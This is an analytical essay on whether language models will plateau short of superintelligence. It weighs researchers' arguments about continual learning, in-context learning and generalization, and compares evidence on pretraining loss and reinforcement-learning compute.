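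Sutton's proposed remedy might even work in a language model. The usual obstacle to learning during use is catastrophic forgetting, in which updating the network on one new example damages what it already knew. Sutton calls this "totally curable". He would give each weight its own rate of change, so that most weights barely move, and would keep adding units with random weights so that the network has new units to learn with. Asked whether this could work for language models, Javed said "absolutely", provided that developers trained a new model from scratch with these methods. If he is right, learning during use is impossible only for models whose weights stay fixed after release.

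Sutton calls language models "an amazing scientific breakthrough" but thinks fluent language is only 20 or 25% of intelligence. He doesn't seem to fear AI that has the rest. When an interviewer asked whether humans would become irrelevant if Oak Lab succeeded, he answered that the world would become more exciting and interesting for them.

### Marcus and Mitchell on reliability and understanding

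Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, thinks language models are too unreliable and generalize too poorly to count as generally intelligent. In their February 2026 essay *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus objected to using benchmark scores as proof that AGI has arrived. AGI originally meant flexible competence across many environments, including unfamiliar ones. A high score may show only that developers trained the model on similar questions.

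One of their examples compares how people and language models rate the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often matched, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models still gave confident answers. This matters for any job that requires knowing when to stop and ask. They also argue that AI can reliably do only a small share of the tasks in most jobs. This economic evidence is weaker, because it rests on two analyses from 2023 and models have changed a great deal since then.

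Marcus wants to combine neural networks with symbolic AI, in which a program follows explicit rules. In such a "neurosymbolic" system, the network recognizes what is in front of it and the symbolic part does the planning. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus cites experiments at Tufts University that compared a neurosymbolic system with two vision-language-action models, which are related to language models and are used to control robots. The experiments were based on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack one piece at a time and never puts a larger piece on a smaller one.

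| System | Success with 3 blocks | Success with 4 blocks (not seen in training) |
|---|---|---|
| Neurosymbolic hybrid | 95% | 78% |
| Best vision-language-action model | 34% | 0% |

The hybrid also used nearly 100 times less energy. But the puzzle suits the hybrid well, because the rules are simple and a conventional planner can solve it exactly. The result is good evidence that a planner helps with such problems, but much weaker evidence about a large language model that can write its own planner. A model that writes a program, runs it and reads the result is already something of a hybrid. So the better language models become at using tools, the less Marcus's remedy requires a new kind of AI.

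Marcus's doubts extend to the models that RLVR produced, which reason at length. In an earlier essay that he quotes in the same post, he predicted that language models "with and without" reasoning would be useful for at least another decade, but said that anyone who considered them a direct route to an AGI that could transform society for the good was kidding themselves. But his claim is about how the reasoning models perform, and it leaves open whether training on many more kinds of task would fix their failures.

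He also thinks scaling laws, which describe how models improve with more data and computing power, are observations that can stop holding. In R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* (2026), he warns that society is making a trillion-dollar bet on AGI being close. The danger he describes is a bad bet on a flawed technology, not an AI takeover.

Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, has studied AI and human cognition for four decades, including how people form abstractions. She is more concerned with what language models understand than with what should replace them. In a 2026 KPCW radio interview, *AI sounds smart but still doesn't understand*, she describes their intelligence as "jagged" because they perform brilliantly one moment and make simple mistakes the next. She thinks they lack common sense, self-awareness and a grounding in the real world.

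An abstraction is useful because it applies to new cases. Someone who understands what a queue is can recognize one at a bakery, in a printer's list of jobs, or among aircraft waiting to land. A test made up only of bakery queues can't distinguish someone who understands the idea from someone who has memorized what bakery queues look like. Test design is therefore central to Mitchell's argument. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she discusses how to measure machine cognition better. Riley (2026), in *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*, mentions a test that he and Mitchell both used to like and now have mixed feelings about.

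Mitchell's statements are about the AI of 2026. They imply the plateau view only if no feasible training could supply common sense, and the lack of common sense today doesn't establish that. She emphasizes the danger that people increasingly trust machines that mimic human thinking. That danger exists at current levels of ability, so it doesn't depend on superintelligence.

### Sutskever and the "age of research"

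Ilya Sutskever wasn't on Byrnes's list, but he has criticized RL training more directly than anyone on it. He was OpenAI's chief scientist and now runs Safe Superintelligence (SSI). In *Ilya Sutskever*, a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he called 2020 to 2025 the "age of scaling", when companies could count on larger pretraining runs to produce better models. He didn't believe another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything, so he said AI was returning to an "age of research".

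Sutskever was puzzled that models did so well on difficult tests yet made elementary mistakes. A model asked to fix a bug might introduce a second one, then bring back the first when asked to fix the second. He suggested that RL may make models too narrowly focused, or that companies, wanting good scores at release, may design RL environments that resemble the tests. If models also generalize poorly, this training would make them look more capable than they are.

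Sutskever compared two students. One practices competitive programming for 10,000 hours, solves every available problem and becomes one of the best. The other practices for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and he thinks language models resemble the first. On this account, adding training environments gives a model more well-practiced skills but not whatever the second student had from the start.

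Sutskever said the fundamental problem is that models generalize "dramatically worse than people", and he doesn't think a more efficient form of RL would fix it. He expects RL to benefit from value functions, which estimate partway through a task how well it is going. A model that spends a thousand steps on a hopeless approach could then learn from the mistake as soon as it gave up, without waiting for a final score. But he thinks anything a value function makes possible is also possible without one, only more slowly.

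Headlines about the end of scaling went further than Sutskever intended. Two days after its report on the interview, The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025) added his clarification that scaling would keep producing improvements and wouldn't stall, but that "something important" would still be missing. Byrnes adopted nearly the same view when he withdrew the word "plateau". Neither will say publicly how he would supply what is missing.

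He does expect superintelligence and takes its risks seriously, and he named his company Safe Superintelligence (SSI). He imagines a system like a very gifted 15-year-old that knows fairly little at first and learns each job by doing it. In August 2026, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* reported unconfirmed speculation that SSI had built a model that updates its weights while reading.

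### The case that the current approach is enough

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told Alex Kantrowitz in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that the debate about how far text models can go was over and that "it is going to go to AGI." He estimated that OpenAI was 70 to 80% of the way to AGI and expected it to get there within a couple of years.

Part of his reasoning, R&D World reported, is that better pretraining makes every later stage easier. A better base model makes fewer mistakes when it tries out ideas, so it learns faster. The arithmetic of RLVR supports this. If better pretraining raises the success rate on a task from 0.1% to 1%, the model needs only about a tenth as many attempts to get a useful training signal. Tasks that were too hard for RL become usable, and the set of abilities that doubters consider permanently out of reach may shrink with each generation of base models.

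Brockman also cited results, saying that new releases had gone from doing about 20% of a person's tasks to about 80%, and that a model had solved in 12 hours a problem that a physicist had been working on for some time. The percentages are rough impressions from someone selling the product. He forecasts only that AGI will handle almost any intellectual task that a person does with a computer, and he expects it to remain "jagged." That forecast could be correct even if LeCun is right about cars and robots.

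*Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026) summarizes a more general argument that Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, made after the Riemann proof. Wang argues that the hardest problems in the AIME mathematics competition demand more intellectual ability than most people need at work. When OpenAI's o3 began solving them in December 2024, models still couldn't do most jobs, which Wang attributes to a lack of context, specialist knowledge and practical means. Over the next two years, developers addressed some of these gaps, and models improved greatly at coding and cybersecurity. The Riemann hypothesis was harder than almost anything in other fields, so Wang expects similar progress in those fields. He says the remaining gaps are "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation". He also expects models to automate all of AI research, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief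 talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals*.

This argument depends on the assumption that tasks which are harder for people also require more of the ability that models have, and the doubters reject it. Sutton mentioned Moravec's paradox, the observation that computers find some advanced human skills easy and ordinary ones, such as seeing and moving, hard. Wang can answer that the skills did spread from competition mathematics to practical programming, as he would have predicted. But programming is also easy to grade, so developers could train for it directly. Success in fields without good graders would be better evidence for his view. Wang also lists know-how and experimentation among the remaining gaps, but they are much of what Sutton means by intelligence.

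Brown, the DeepMind researcher who debated LeCun, said that models solve Mathematical Olympiad problems that weren't in their training data, and that researchers have found that the networks developed computational pathways for mathematics that nobody programmed. He compared training to evolution, in which a simple objective produced complex abilities, and saw no sign of the gains leveling off. This is a good answer to the view that predicting tokens can teach only superficial imitation, but it doesn't show that the gains will extend to every ability that matters.

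People who take rapid progress seriously disagree about how far it will go in the next few years. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a November 2026 discussion hosted by Patel (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo gave a more than 50% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Ege Erdil put the chance at around 20%, and his median date for full automation was 2040.

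### How much the doubters' agreement counts for

| Researcher | What is missing | How this bears on RL | Danger emphasized |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | Understanding of the physical world | Objects to token prediction; wants systems that also learn by acting | Little from language models |
| Sutton | Learning during use | Wants RL that never stops | None; expects a more exciting world |
| Marcus | Reliability and generalization | Doubts reasoning models too | A trillion-dollar bet on flawed technology |
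| Mitchell | Common sense and grounding | Describes current AI, however trained | Misplaced trust |
| Sutskever | Human-like generalization | Expects further gains from RL, but not enough | Unsafe superintelligence |

These researchers have not independently identified the same missing ability, which would have been strong evidence that it is a real obstacle. Some of their remedies also conflict. Marcus wants to build explicit rules into AI systems. Sutton drew the opposite lesson from living through an earlier era of symbolic AI. In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", he argued that methods that scale with computing power eventually beat those that rely on human knowledge. He accepts that built-in knowledge can help, but says that in practice its advocates tend to neglect learning.

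Several of these explanations could be right at once, and one permanent gap in an essential ability would be enough to keep language models from reaching superintelligence. How likely this is depends much less on the number of well-known doubters than on whether their reasons are independent. Suppose there are four proposed gaps, each with a 20% chance of being permanent and essential. If the four are independent, the chance that at least one is both is 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%. But they may all come from a single intuition, that systems which learn so differently from people can't match them. The explanations would then tend to be right or wrong together, and the chance could be as low as 20%.

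Some of the researchers' reasons overlap. LeCun and Sutskever both stress how much more people learn from limited experience than models do. Sutton and Sutskever both want systems that keep learning on the job, and LeCun and Sutton both want agents that can predict the results of their actions and use those predictions to plan. These shared reasons deserve more weight than the shared doubt about language models. Based on them, a doubter could test how much practice a model needs to learn something new and whether it can keep the skill afterwards.

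The researchers agree even less on the full argument that language models will neither become superintelligent nor hasten the arrival of superintelligence. Sutton comes closest to defending it, because he denies that context can replace changes to the weights and that generative AI can make real discoveries. LeCun and Sutskever say that something essential is missing, but that alone doesn't rule out language models helping to invent it. Marcus's case for hybrid systems suggests that conventional software can make up for at least some of what a language model lacks. Mitchell describes deficiencies that further training might or might not remove.

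Both sides have financial interests in the dispute. Brockman and Wang work for companies that have spent enormous sums on language models. LeCun, Sutton and Sutskever run companies that depend on investors believing something else is needed.

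## Theoretical arguments about learning after training

Sutton complains that the weights of a deployed model never change, and the usual reply is that the model can take notes instead. Byrnes thinks notes can't substitute for changing the weights. He argues this in a 2026 post, *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, and at greater length in his replies to its comments. If he is right, no feasible training will let a language model build up a new field of knowledge after release, and a longer context won't make up for that. He told readers not to conclude from the post alone that language models can't become superintelligent, but its argument supports the first and third premises of the plateau view.

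### Byrnes's claims and the sealed data center

Byrnes defines "real" continual learning strictly. His examples are DeepMind's 2013 program that learned to play Atari games, the game-playing system AlphaZero, and the human brain. Each permanently changes its weights (or, in the brain, its connections), grows more competent the longer it runs, and can discover strategies that nobody has shown it. A chatbot that stores a user's favorite color in a database doesn't qualify. He also writes that no set of notes could let a 15-year-old skip the 20 years of work it takes to become a world expert.

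Other researchers use the term more loosely. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey of the field, also counts changes to the software around a model. By that standard many AI agents already learn continually, so part of the disagreement is verbal. By Byrnes's standard, the argument comes down to four claims:

1. Imitation can't teach a model to learn continually.
2. RLVR can't teach it either.
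3. A model can't fluently use a set of new concepts that are in its context but not in its weights.
4. A closed system of language models can't form useful new concepts and train them into itself.

Claims 1 and 2 have the same basis. Byrnes holds that the only practical way to find out what millions of weight updates would produce is to run them. Suppose a transformer is trained on records of the Atari program improving over a million steps, and its developers then freeze its weights. It may imitate the program as a beginner or as an expert. But to keep improving beyond the records, it would have to reproduce in its activations (the temporary numbers it computes while processing its input) what the Atari program did by changing its weights. A computer with unlimited power could try every algorithm until it found the Atari program's own, but a transformer can only get as close to that algorithm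 as its fixed network allows. The same limit applies if rewards rather than imitation shaped the network, so claim 1 is a special case of claim 2.

Claim 3 needs its own argument, because a model that can't run a learning algorithm in its activations might still understand a good textbook. Claim 4 does too, because a system that retrains itself does change its weights. Byrnes accepts that this would count as real continual learning, but he doesn't expect it to work on language models. When a commenter asked why not, he wrote "Time will tell!" and withdrew from the argument.

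Byrnes applies the claims to Dario Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter," imagining the data center sealed for the equivalent of 100 years. Human geniuses would develop new sciences and schools of philosophy in that time. Language models with fixed weights could write papers for one another, and the early papers, which would combine known ideas, might be good. But papers would soon depend on several new concepts at once, each explained only in earlier papers. If claim 3 is true, the models would get stuck there, however many copies were at work.

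If the models could also retrain themselves on their own papers, the new concepts would enter the weights and claim 3 would no longer stop them. The prediction would then depend on claim 4, which Byrnes has defended least. (Over a single minute he thinks future language models might keep up with the human geniuses, since people can't learn much in a minute either.)

### Training a model to learn from its context

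Researchers who study "in-context RL" reject the first two claims. *TR-ICRL* (2026) states their hypothesis that a network with fixed weights can carry out a reinforcement learning procedure by processing a record of its past attempts. RL could plausibly produce this ability, because if a model can earn the reward on a long task only by learning something early and using it later, training will strengthen whatever makes that possible. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) describes training language models this way, over repeated attempts. Earlier studies often found that models without such training explored inconsistently even in simple problems, such as choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts.

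Byrnes thinks much of this literature confuses learning from a teacher with learning how to learn. For example, someone who watches a friend take 20 tries to beat a video-game boss may then win on the second try, but has learned only how to beat that boss. He proposed an easy test in which the training records end well before the teacher reaches its best play, to see whether the imitator keeps improving beyond anything in them. A commenter offered a graph as a positive result, then conceded that he had misread it.

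Another commenter reported that he had trained a recurrent network to imitate a standard rule for the slot-machine problem over 50 steps, and that it went on learning correctly up to step 100. That counts against the most absolute version of claim 1. But the network only had to keep track of a count and an average for each machine, while the Atari program adjusts a whole network of weights.

There is also a gap between claims 1 and 2, because an imitator has to match a particular learning algorithm, while a model in RL may use any procedure that earns the reward. Even if nobody can get the results of a million weight updates without running them, a different procedure might get results that are just as useful. Byrnes's best answer is that even ambitious automated searches for learning algorithms cover a space of only about 100 bits, far less information than the code of such an algorithm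 contains. That makes success look unlikely, but it doesn't prove that the search must fail.

### Concepts that exist only in the context

Byrnes illustrates claim 3 with a thought experiment. Developers train a language model on data without linear algebra or anything derived from it. They then put several linear algebra textbooks in its context and ask hard questions that go beyond the books. Byrnes strongly predicts that the model would fail. A reader can't understand a sentence about eigenvectors without understanding matrices, or get much from a sentence about matrices without having seen a vector. A student who reads for weeks changes her brain along the way, so that page 10 eventually makes sense and helps her with page 200, whereas the model's weights stay the same throughout.

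A transformer passes each token through a fixed stack of layers, and information moves only from lower layers to higher ones. What layer 7 computes for one token can't reach layer 4 when the model processes a later token. The number of layers therefore limits how many steps of reasoning can build on one another before the model produces its next token.

A model that reasons in writing can get around this limit, because each token it writes goes back in at the bottom layer. One commenter argued that a model could write explanations suited to itself, which its early layers would quickly turn into usable representations for later tokens. RL could train it to write better explanations, and to notice when one wasn't working and try another. Byrnes replied that the notes would only be more textbook material. He doesn't believe any text could explain eigenvectors to such a model in the single pass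 it has to choose its next token.

Whether a model can learn from notes probably depends on how well it can turn them into usable knowledge each time it needs them, rather than on storage space. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, each token carries at most 17 bits, so a million tokens of notes hold at most about 2 megabytes. The weights of a large model take up hundreds of gigabytes, but the text of a linear algebra course also fits in a few megabytes, and students can learn the subject from it.

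Nobody appears to have run the linear algebra experiment. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) came closest in *Introducing talkie*. They trained language models, the largest with 13 billion weights, only on text from before 1931. They then showed a series of these models some Python functions and asked for new ones, allowing 100 attempts at each problem. All the correct programs were single lines or small changes to the examples. One model turned a function for encoding messages into one for decoding them by changing a plus sign to a minus.

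This is roughly what Byrnes would predict. However, the models were small, they had no textbook to read, and they hadn't been through the RLVR that teaches models to reason at length. Their scores also rose slowly but steadily with scale, so the limit doesn't look permanent.

Tests of larger models mostly involve new facts and rules rather than new concepts. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has 500 expert-written contexts full of invented or obscure material, such as the legal system of a fictional country, and 1,899 tasks that depend on them. Ten leading models of the time solved 17.2% of the tasks on average, and 11.8% in the hardest category, which included finding laws in experimental data. The best model, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7% overall. Without the context, the success rate fell below 1%. Those models are now well out of date. A fictional legal system also uses familiar concepts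 such as precedent, so the test probably measures careful reading more than the ability Byrnes has in mind.

The same is true of new words, which are usually labels for things a model could already describe. In *KoAGE* (2026), a test of recent Korean vocabulary, proprietary models could define only 11.1% of words coined after their training data ended, compared with 34.7% of older ones. But they chose the right word for a given context 83.3% of the time, even with the newer words.

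*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing a new structure. The researchers assigned ordinary words to the squares of a hidden grid and generated a long sequence by moving at random between neighboring squares. Inside open-weight models, the representations of the words came to mirror the grid. But the models did badly when they had to infer a rule from examples, such as "move two squares down", and apply it to a new word. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, which reason at length, had some success when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy collapsed on grids.

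A model can absorb a structure and still be unable to use it, which fits Byrnes's view. But the Gemini models got nearly everything right once the researchers listed the coordinates of each word. A textbook also states its structure explicitly, so we can't conclude from this result that the linear algebra experiment would fail.

### Notes and weight updates compared

Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, directly compared learning through context with learning through weight updates. They gave Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small model, 109 tasks in a code repository, a suite of apps, a simulated laboratory and a database. The model made 16 attempts at each task, but only attempts made before it had learned anything from that task counted towards its score, so a good score required lessons from earlier tasks. Between tasks, the model could keep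 records of past attempts in its context, update a small set of added weights, or do both.

| What changed between tasks | Average success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.8% |
| Weights, by self-distillation | 27.1% |
| Weights, by RLVR | 37.0% |
| Context (best of four methods) | 49.4% |
| Context and weights, by RLVR | 51.6% |

Context alone added about 21 points, and RLVR alone about 8. When the model could consult past attempts, it spent less time looking things up but often skipped checks the new task required. On the database tasks, for example, it increasingly submitted an answer without running a query first. Adding RLVR restored much of this checking.

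This is good evidence against the claim that an agent can't learn on the job without changing its weights. It is weaker evidence against Byrnes's argument, because the model only had to learn the details of a familiar kind of environment, and each series had 21 to 44 tasks. On the database tasks, which formed the longest series, context did about as well as RLVR (32.7% and 33.1%). The results over thousands of tasks could be quite different.

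*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) is less favorable to notes. It compares eight methods on Qwen3-8B, which had to learn to use tools, then answer financial questions, then answer biology questions. A method that rewrites the model's instructions raised its financial score by almost 40%, but nearly all of the gain disappeared when training moved on to biology. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because Mirtaheri and colleagues kept full records of related tasks, while in this one a single set of instructions had to serve three unrelated subjects. No method was best throughout. When the researchers used monthly copies of Wikipedia to change facts instead of subjects, online RL adapted best.

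### Retraining and closed systems

In the same comparison, only a form of self-distillation finished with all three scores at or above their starting levels. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) introduced the method. A copy of the model is given an expert's demonstration in its context and acts as the teacher. The student is the same model without the demonstration, and training moves its answers towards the teacher's. This transfers what the model picked up from its context into its weights. In the paper's experiments, one model learned several skills in succession without getting worse at the earlier ones.

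A simpler approach is to keep pretraining on newer text. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) reports doing this with six models of 1 to 8 billion weights, then testing them on questions about events later than any of the text. The average score rose from about 0.49 to 0.52 out of 1, but the largest model didn't improve. Companies already do something similar on a much larger scale whenever they release a new version. One commenter on Byrnes's post argued that a line of models therefore learns continually, even if no single model does.

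These methods weaken the objection that language models can't keep up with changes in the world. They don't test claim 4, because people supplied the demonstrations and wrote the news. Byrnes argues that people invented language, mathematics and science "without angels dropping new training data from the heavens." A line of models that improves because people keep writing new textbooks would stop improving in the sealed data center.

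A closed system seems most likely to succeed in mathematics. A model can propose theorems, try to prove them, check the proofs with a proof checker such as Lean, and train on the ones that pass. A commenter cited a newly published system of this kind to Byrnes as a reason to doubt claim 4. Byrnes replied that people did mathematics long before proof checkers existed, so the resemblance to human progress was misleading.

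That is a fair point about how people learn, but it does little to support the prediction, since the models in a sealed data center could run Lean. A better objection is that a proof checker can confirm that a proof is valid but can't show whether a new definition was worth introducing. Developers might address this in mathematics by rewarding definitions that make later proofs shorter. In most sciences the corresponding test is an experiment, which a sealed data center can't run, although human geniuses confined there would face the same limit.

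### Benson-Tilsen on understanding and new concepts

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who has worked on AI alignment, also thinks language models lack something essential, but he doesn't expect weight updates to supply it. He says someone who deeply understands an idea can find new instances of it, reshape it to fit new constraints, and see what new evidence implies for it. Language models learn many partial concepts from enormous amounts of data. In his view, a model that kept training in the same way during use would gain more of these partial concepts but still wouldn't form new concepts as quickly as people do.

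He accuses optimists of imagining how much a person would gain from feedback or a long-term memory, then assuming that a language model would gain as much. The person benefits because they already have other abilities, which the model may lack. The criticism also applies to some doubters, including anyone who treats continual learning as the only missing piece.

Benson-Tilsen doesn't count every novelty as a new concept. He could write a short program that fills the blanks in a template (say, a kind of space in which any subset with one property must also have another) and prints thousands of definitions, some of which would probably be new and useful. He was also unmoved by AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that found ways to multiply matrices with fewer multiplications. In AlphaEvolve, a language model proposes changes to programs and an automatic test keeps the best ones. He expects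 many gains wherever a system can work through the algebra mechanically. He would be alarmed by a model that produced concepts as good as a human scientist's, at a comparable rate. A proof of a famous conjecture wouldn't be enough by itself, because he would also need to see whether mathematicians adopted the ideas in it.

Benson-Tilsen once proposed a more specific test, which was to remove angular momentum from the training data and see whether the model could learn to answer questions about it from a few examples. Another commenter expected a reasoning model to pass by noticing that the same quantity recurred in the problems. Benson-Tilsen replied that this wouldn't surprise him very much and that his example had been confused. Physicists had worked out angular momentum in detail well before anyone explicitly developed the cross product, the operation now used to define it, so it wasn't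 clear how much else the developers should remove. He said most important concepts are similarly spread out over intellectual history. He has since allowed that models may show some impoverished form of concept formation.

Some of Benson-Tilsen's critics doubt that new concepts matter so much. One thinks creativity is mostly combining existing ideas, and that the best thinkers have better building blocks and search through them more efficiently. Another points out that powerful new concepts are rare and spread slowly, so a system that used existing ones very skillfully could still be superhuman. In that case, superintelligence might not need what language models lack, even if Benson-Tilsen is right about what that is.

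### What theory can settle

Theoretical arguments can establish some facts without experiments. If a model's weights are fixed, anything it learns after release has to be in its context or in the tools and files it can access. The number of layers limits how many successive steps it can take before producing a token. A model that imitates a teacher well doesn't necessarily have the teacher's ability to keep improving.

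These arguments can't establish how far a model could get within those limits. Byrnes grants that, in a trivial sense, a language model with a suitable context could do anything, since it could simulate a computer one step at a time. When he calls something impossible, he means it is impractical. Whether it is impractical depends on how much a model can learn from a million tokens of notes and how quickly that amount grows with scale and with RL, both of which have to be measured.

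Without measurements, people can also easily explain away a surprise. A commenter worried that Byrnes's reasoning, applied ten years earlier, would have ruled out models that do eight-hour programming tasks. Byrnes replied that those tasks involve no real learning for a system that has read 2 billion lines of code, which a person would need 100 years to read, day and night. He may be right, but a doubter could say this about any task after a model succeeds at it. The linear algebra experiment avoids this problem because Byrnes has already predicted the result. A convincing version would test models of several sizes, with and without extensive RL, and compare them with a model that had trained on the textbooks.

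### Patel's dilemma

The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel raised a similar doubt in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He noted that AI companies were paying for RL environments that teach models to navigate a web browser or build financial models in Excel, whereas people don't have to practice with every piece of software they might one day use. He argued that if models will soon learn such skills on the job, training them in advance is pointless, and if they won't, AGI (which he defines as AI that could automate, say, 95% of knowledge work) isn't close.

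Patel illustrated the problem with a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher told her that this was a textbook problem and easy to train for. Patel thought the researcher had missed the point, because a lab can't build one training pipeline for its own way of preparing slides and then another for the next small task, and most jobs involve many such tasks every day.

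One reply is that companies need to drill skills into models only until they have an automated AI researcher. Millions of copies of it could then work out how to make AI learn from experience. Patel found it very implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that has occupied people for most of a century. He also argued that companies must expect their models to remain poor at learning on the job, because they teach them to make PowerPoint slides, a skill that automating AI research doesn't require.

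That last inference is weak, because PowerPoint skills bring in revenue now, and a company that expected models to learn on the job within three years would still want customers in the meantime. Patel's two options also leave out the possibility that drilling models in enough different environments might produce a general skill of working out unfamiliar situations, just as pretraining on enough text produced general knowledge. This possibility contradicts claim 2, so the experiments on in-context learning matter for both arguments.

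Patel expects gradual progress. He predicted that in 2026 companies would release something they called continual learning, that reaching human-level continual learning might take another 5 to 10 years, and that AGI would come in the next decade or two.

A commenter on his essay thought it could happen sooner. If models automate all the coding and much of the analysis in AI research, the commenter suggested, the remaining 5 to 15 years of work might take 1 to 3. The commenter also suggested that a company's models, considered as a group, could notice that they lacked a skill, build environments to practice it, and retrain themselves. Even if the group needed 1,000 times as much practice as a person, 10,000 copies practicing at once at a person's pace would learn the skill in a tenth of the time a person would take. The commenter conceded that this works only for skills that many copies can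 practice in parallel. The group couldn't learn to win a war this way, because it can't send 1,000 copies into 1,000 different wars.

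## How much progress comes from reinforcement learning and what more would cost

Reinforcement learning (RL) uses computing power, so the amount a company can buy limits how many environments it can train its models in. Some skeptics expect developers to run out of resources before language models become transformative. Their case would be strong if RL produced most of the recent progress and each further gain required far more computing power than the last.

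### Pretraining without reasoning training

Companies usually change both pretraining and RL between models, so it's hard to tell how much each contributed. Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, helps separate the two. It measures how badly a base model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better, and RL doesn't affect it because RL comes afterwards. Companies rarely publish these figures. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, released his company's in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on November 22, 2026. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded with Anthropic's in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* on December 4.

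The most useful case is GPT-4.5, a large model that OpenAI released in early 2025 without training it to reason at length. A Chinese account of Kaplan's post, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), gives the loss of several OpenAI models and their scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks:

| Model | Trained to reason at length | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
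|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | Yes | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | Yes | 0.902 | 149 |

Better pretraining gave GPT-4.5 a 10-point lead over GPT-4o, while reasoning training gave o3 a 22-point lead with almost no change in loss. Anthropic's models followed the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, but their scores rose from 130 to 132.9 and then to 140.5 with 3.7, the company's first reasoning model. The comparison somewhat overstates RL's contribution, because reasoning models also use much more inference compute. Even so, a company that relied on pretraining alone in early 2025 would have fallen well behind.

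In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi notes that GPT-5.2 had about the same loss as GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from what it did after pretraining. But OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokens are longer, each is harder to predict, and comparing the losses may miss some improvement.

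In 2026, pretraining loss began to fall faster. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 per year from 2022 to early 2026 and then by about 0.156 per year, roughly seven times as fast. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had a loss of 0.761 and an unreleased model had 0.732. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed the figures as rare evidence from a closed laboratory that pretraining can still improve. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artifact of measurement, and OpenAI acknowledges that it tested the models on a small amount of text. But Anthropic's loss, measured on different data, also fell faster in 2026.

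Pachocki thinks pretraining creates a model's intelligence and that methods such as RL mostly harness it. He reports that OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking mathematics after an upgrade to a base model with a loss of about 0.76. This suggests that pretraining mattered, but thezvi points out that everything about these models was improving at the same time. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), METR, the evaluation group that published Cotra and Denain's analysis, also found no comparable acceleration in a broad index of capabilities. Loss alone is therefore a poor guide to what a finished model can do.

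Others have looked for RL's effect in the pace of progress. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in its capabilities index to April 2024 and notes that this roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models, although OpenAI didn't announce o1 until five months later. In a late 2026 post to a running LessWrong thread, *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist (2024) observed that the 2024 acceleration was confined to OpenAI's models and that Anthropic's models had a similar one in late 2025. Many people attribute Anthropic's acceleration to coding agents that speed up research, but nostalgebraist suggests that both companies got the same one-time doubling of pace from large-scale RL, at different times. If so, RL has not kept raising the rate of progress at either company.

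### How much of the training budget goes to RL

DeepSeek's RL run for R1-Zero used only 3.75% as much compute as pretraining, according to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025). OpenAI increased its RL compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3, and xAI made a similar increase between Grok 3 and Grok 4. A chart in xAI's launch video for Grok 4, in July 2025, suggested that its RL compute had caught up with its pretraining compute. In October 2025, Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached that point but were probably close.

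No comparable figure exists for the leading models of 2026, and the 20% share that a LessWrong commenter suggested to Byrnes was only an impression. Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations in total to train, and many took considerably less. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, notes that the company later clarified that this total includes RL. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" leaves room for the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, to have used more.

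The limit still allows a great deal of RL. DeepSeek used roughly 3.3 × 10^24 operations to pretrain its base model, by the usual rule of thumb of six operations per active weight per token. That implies about 1.2 × 10^23 operations for R1-Zero's RL. If Anthropic used half of 10^26 operations for RL, that would be about 400 times as much as DeepSeek used for R1-Zero's.

### How much a model learns from each attempt

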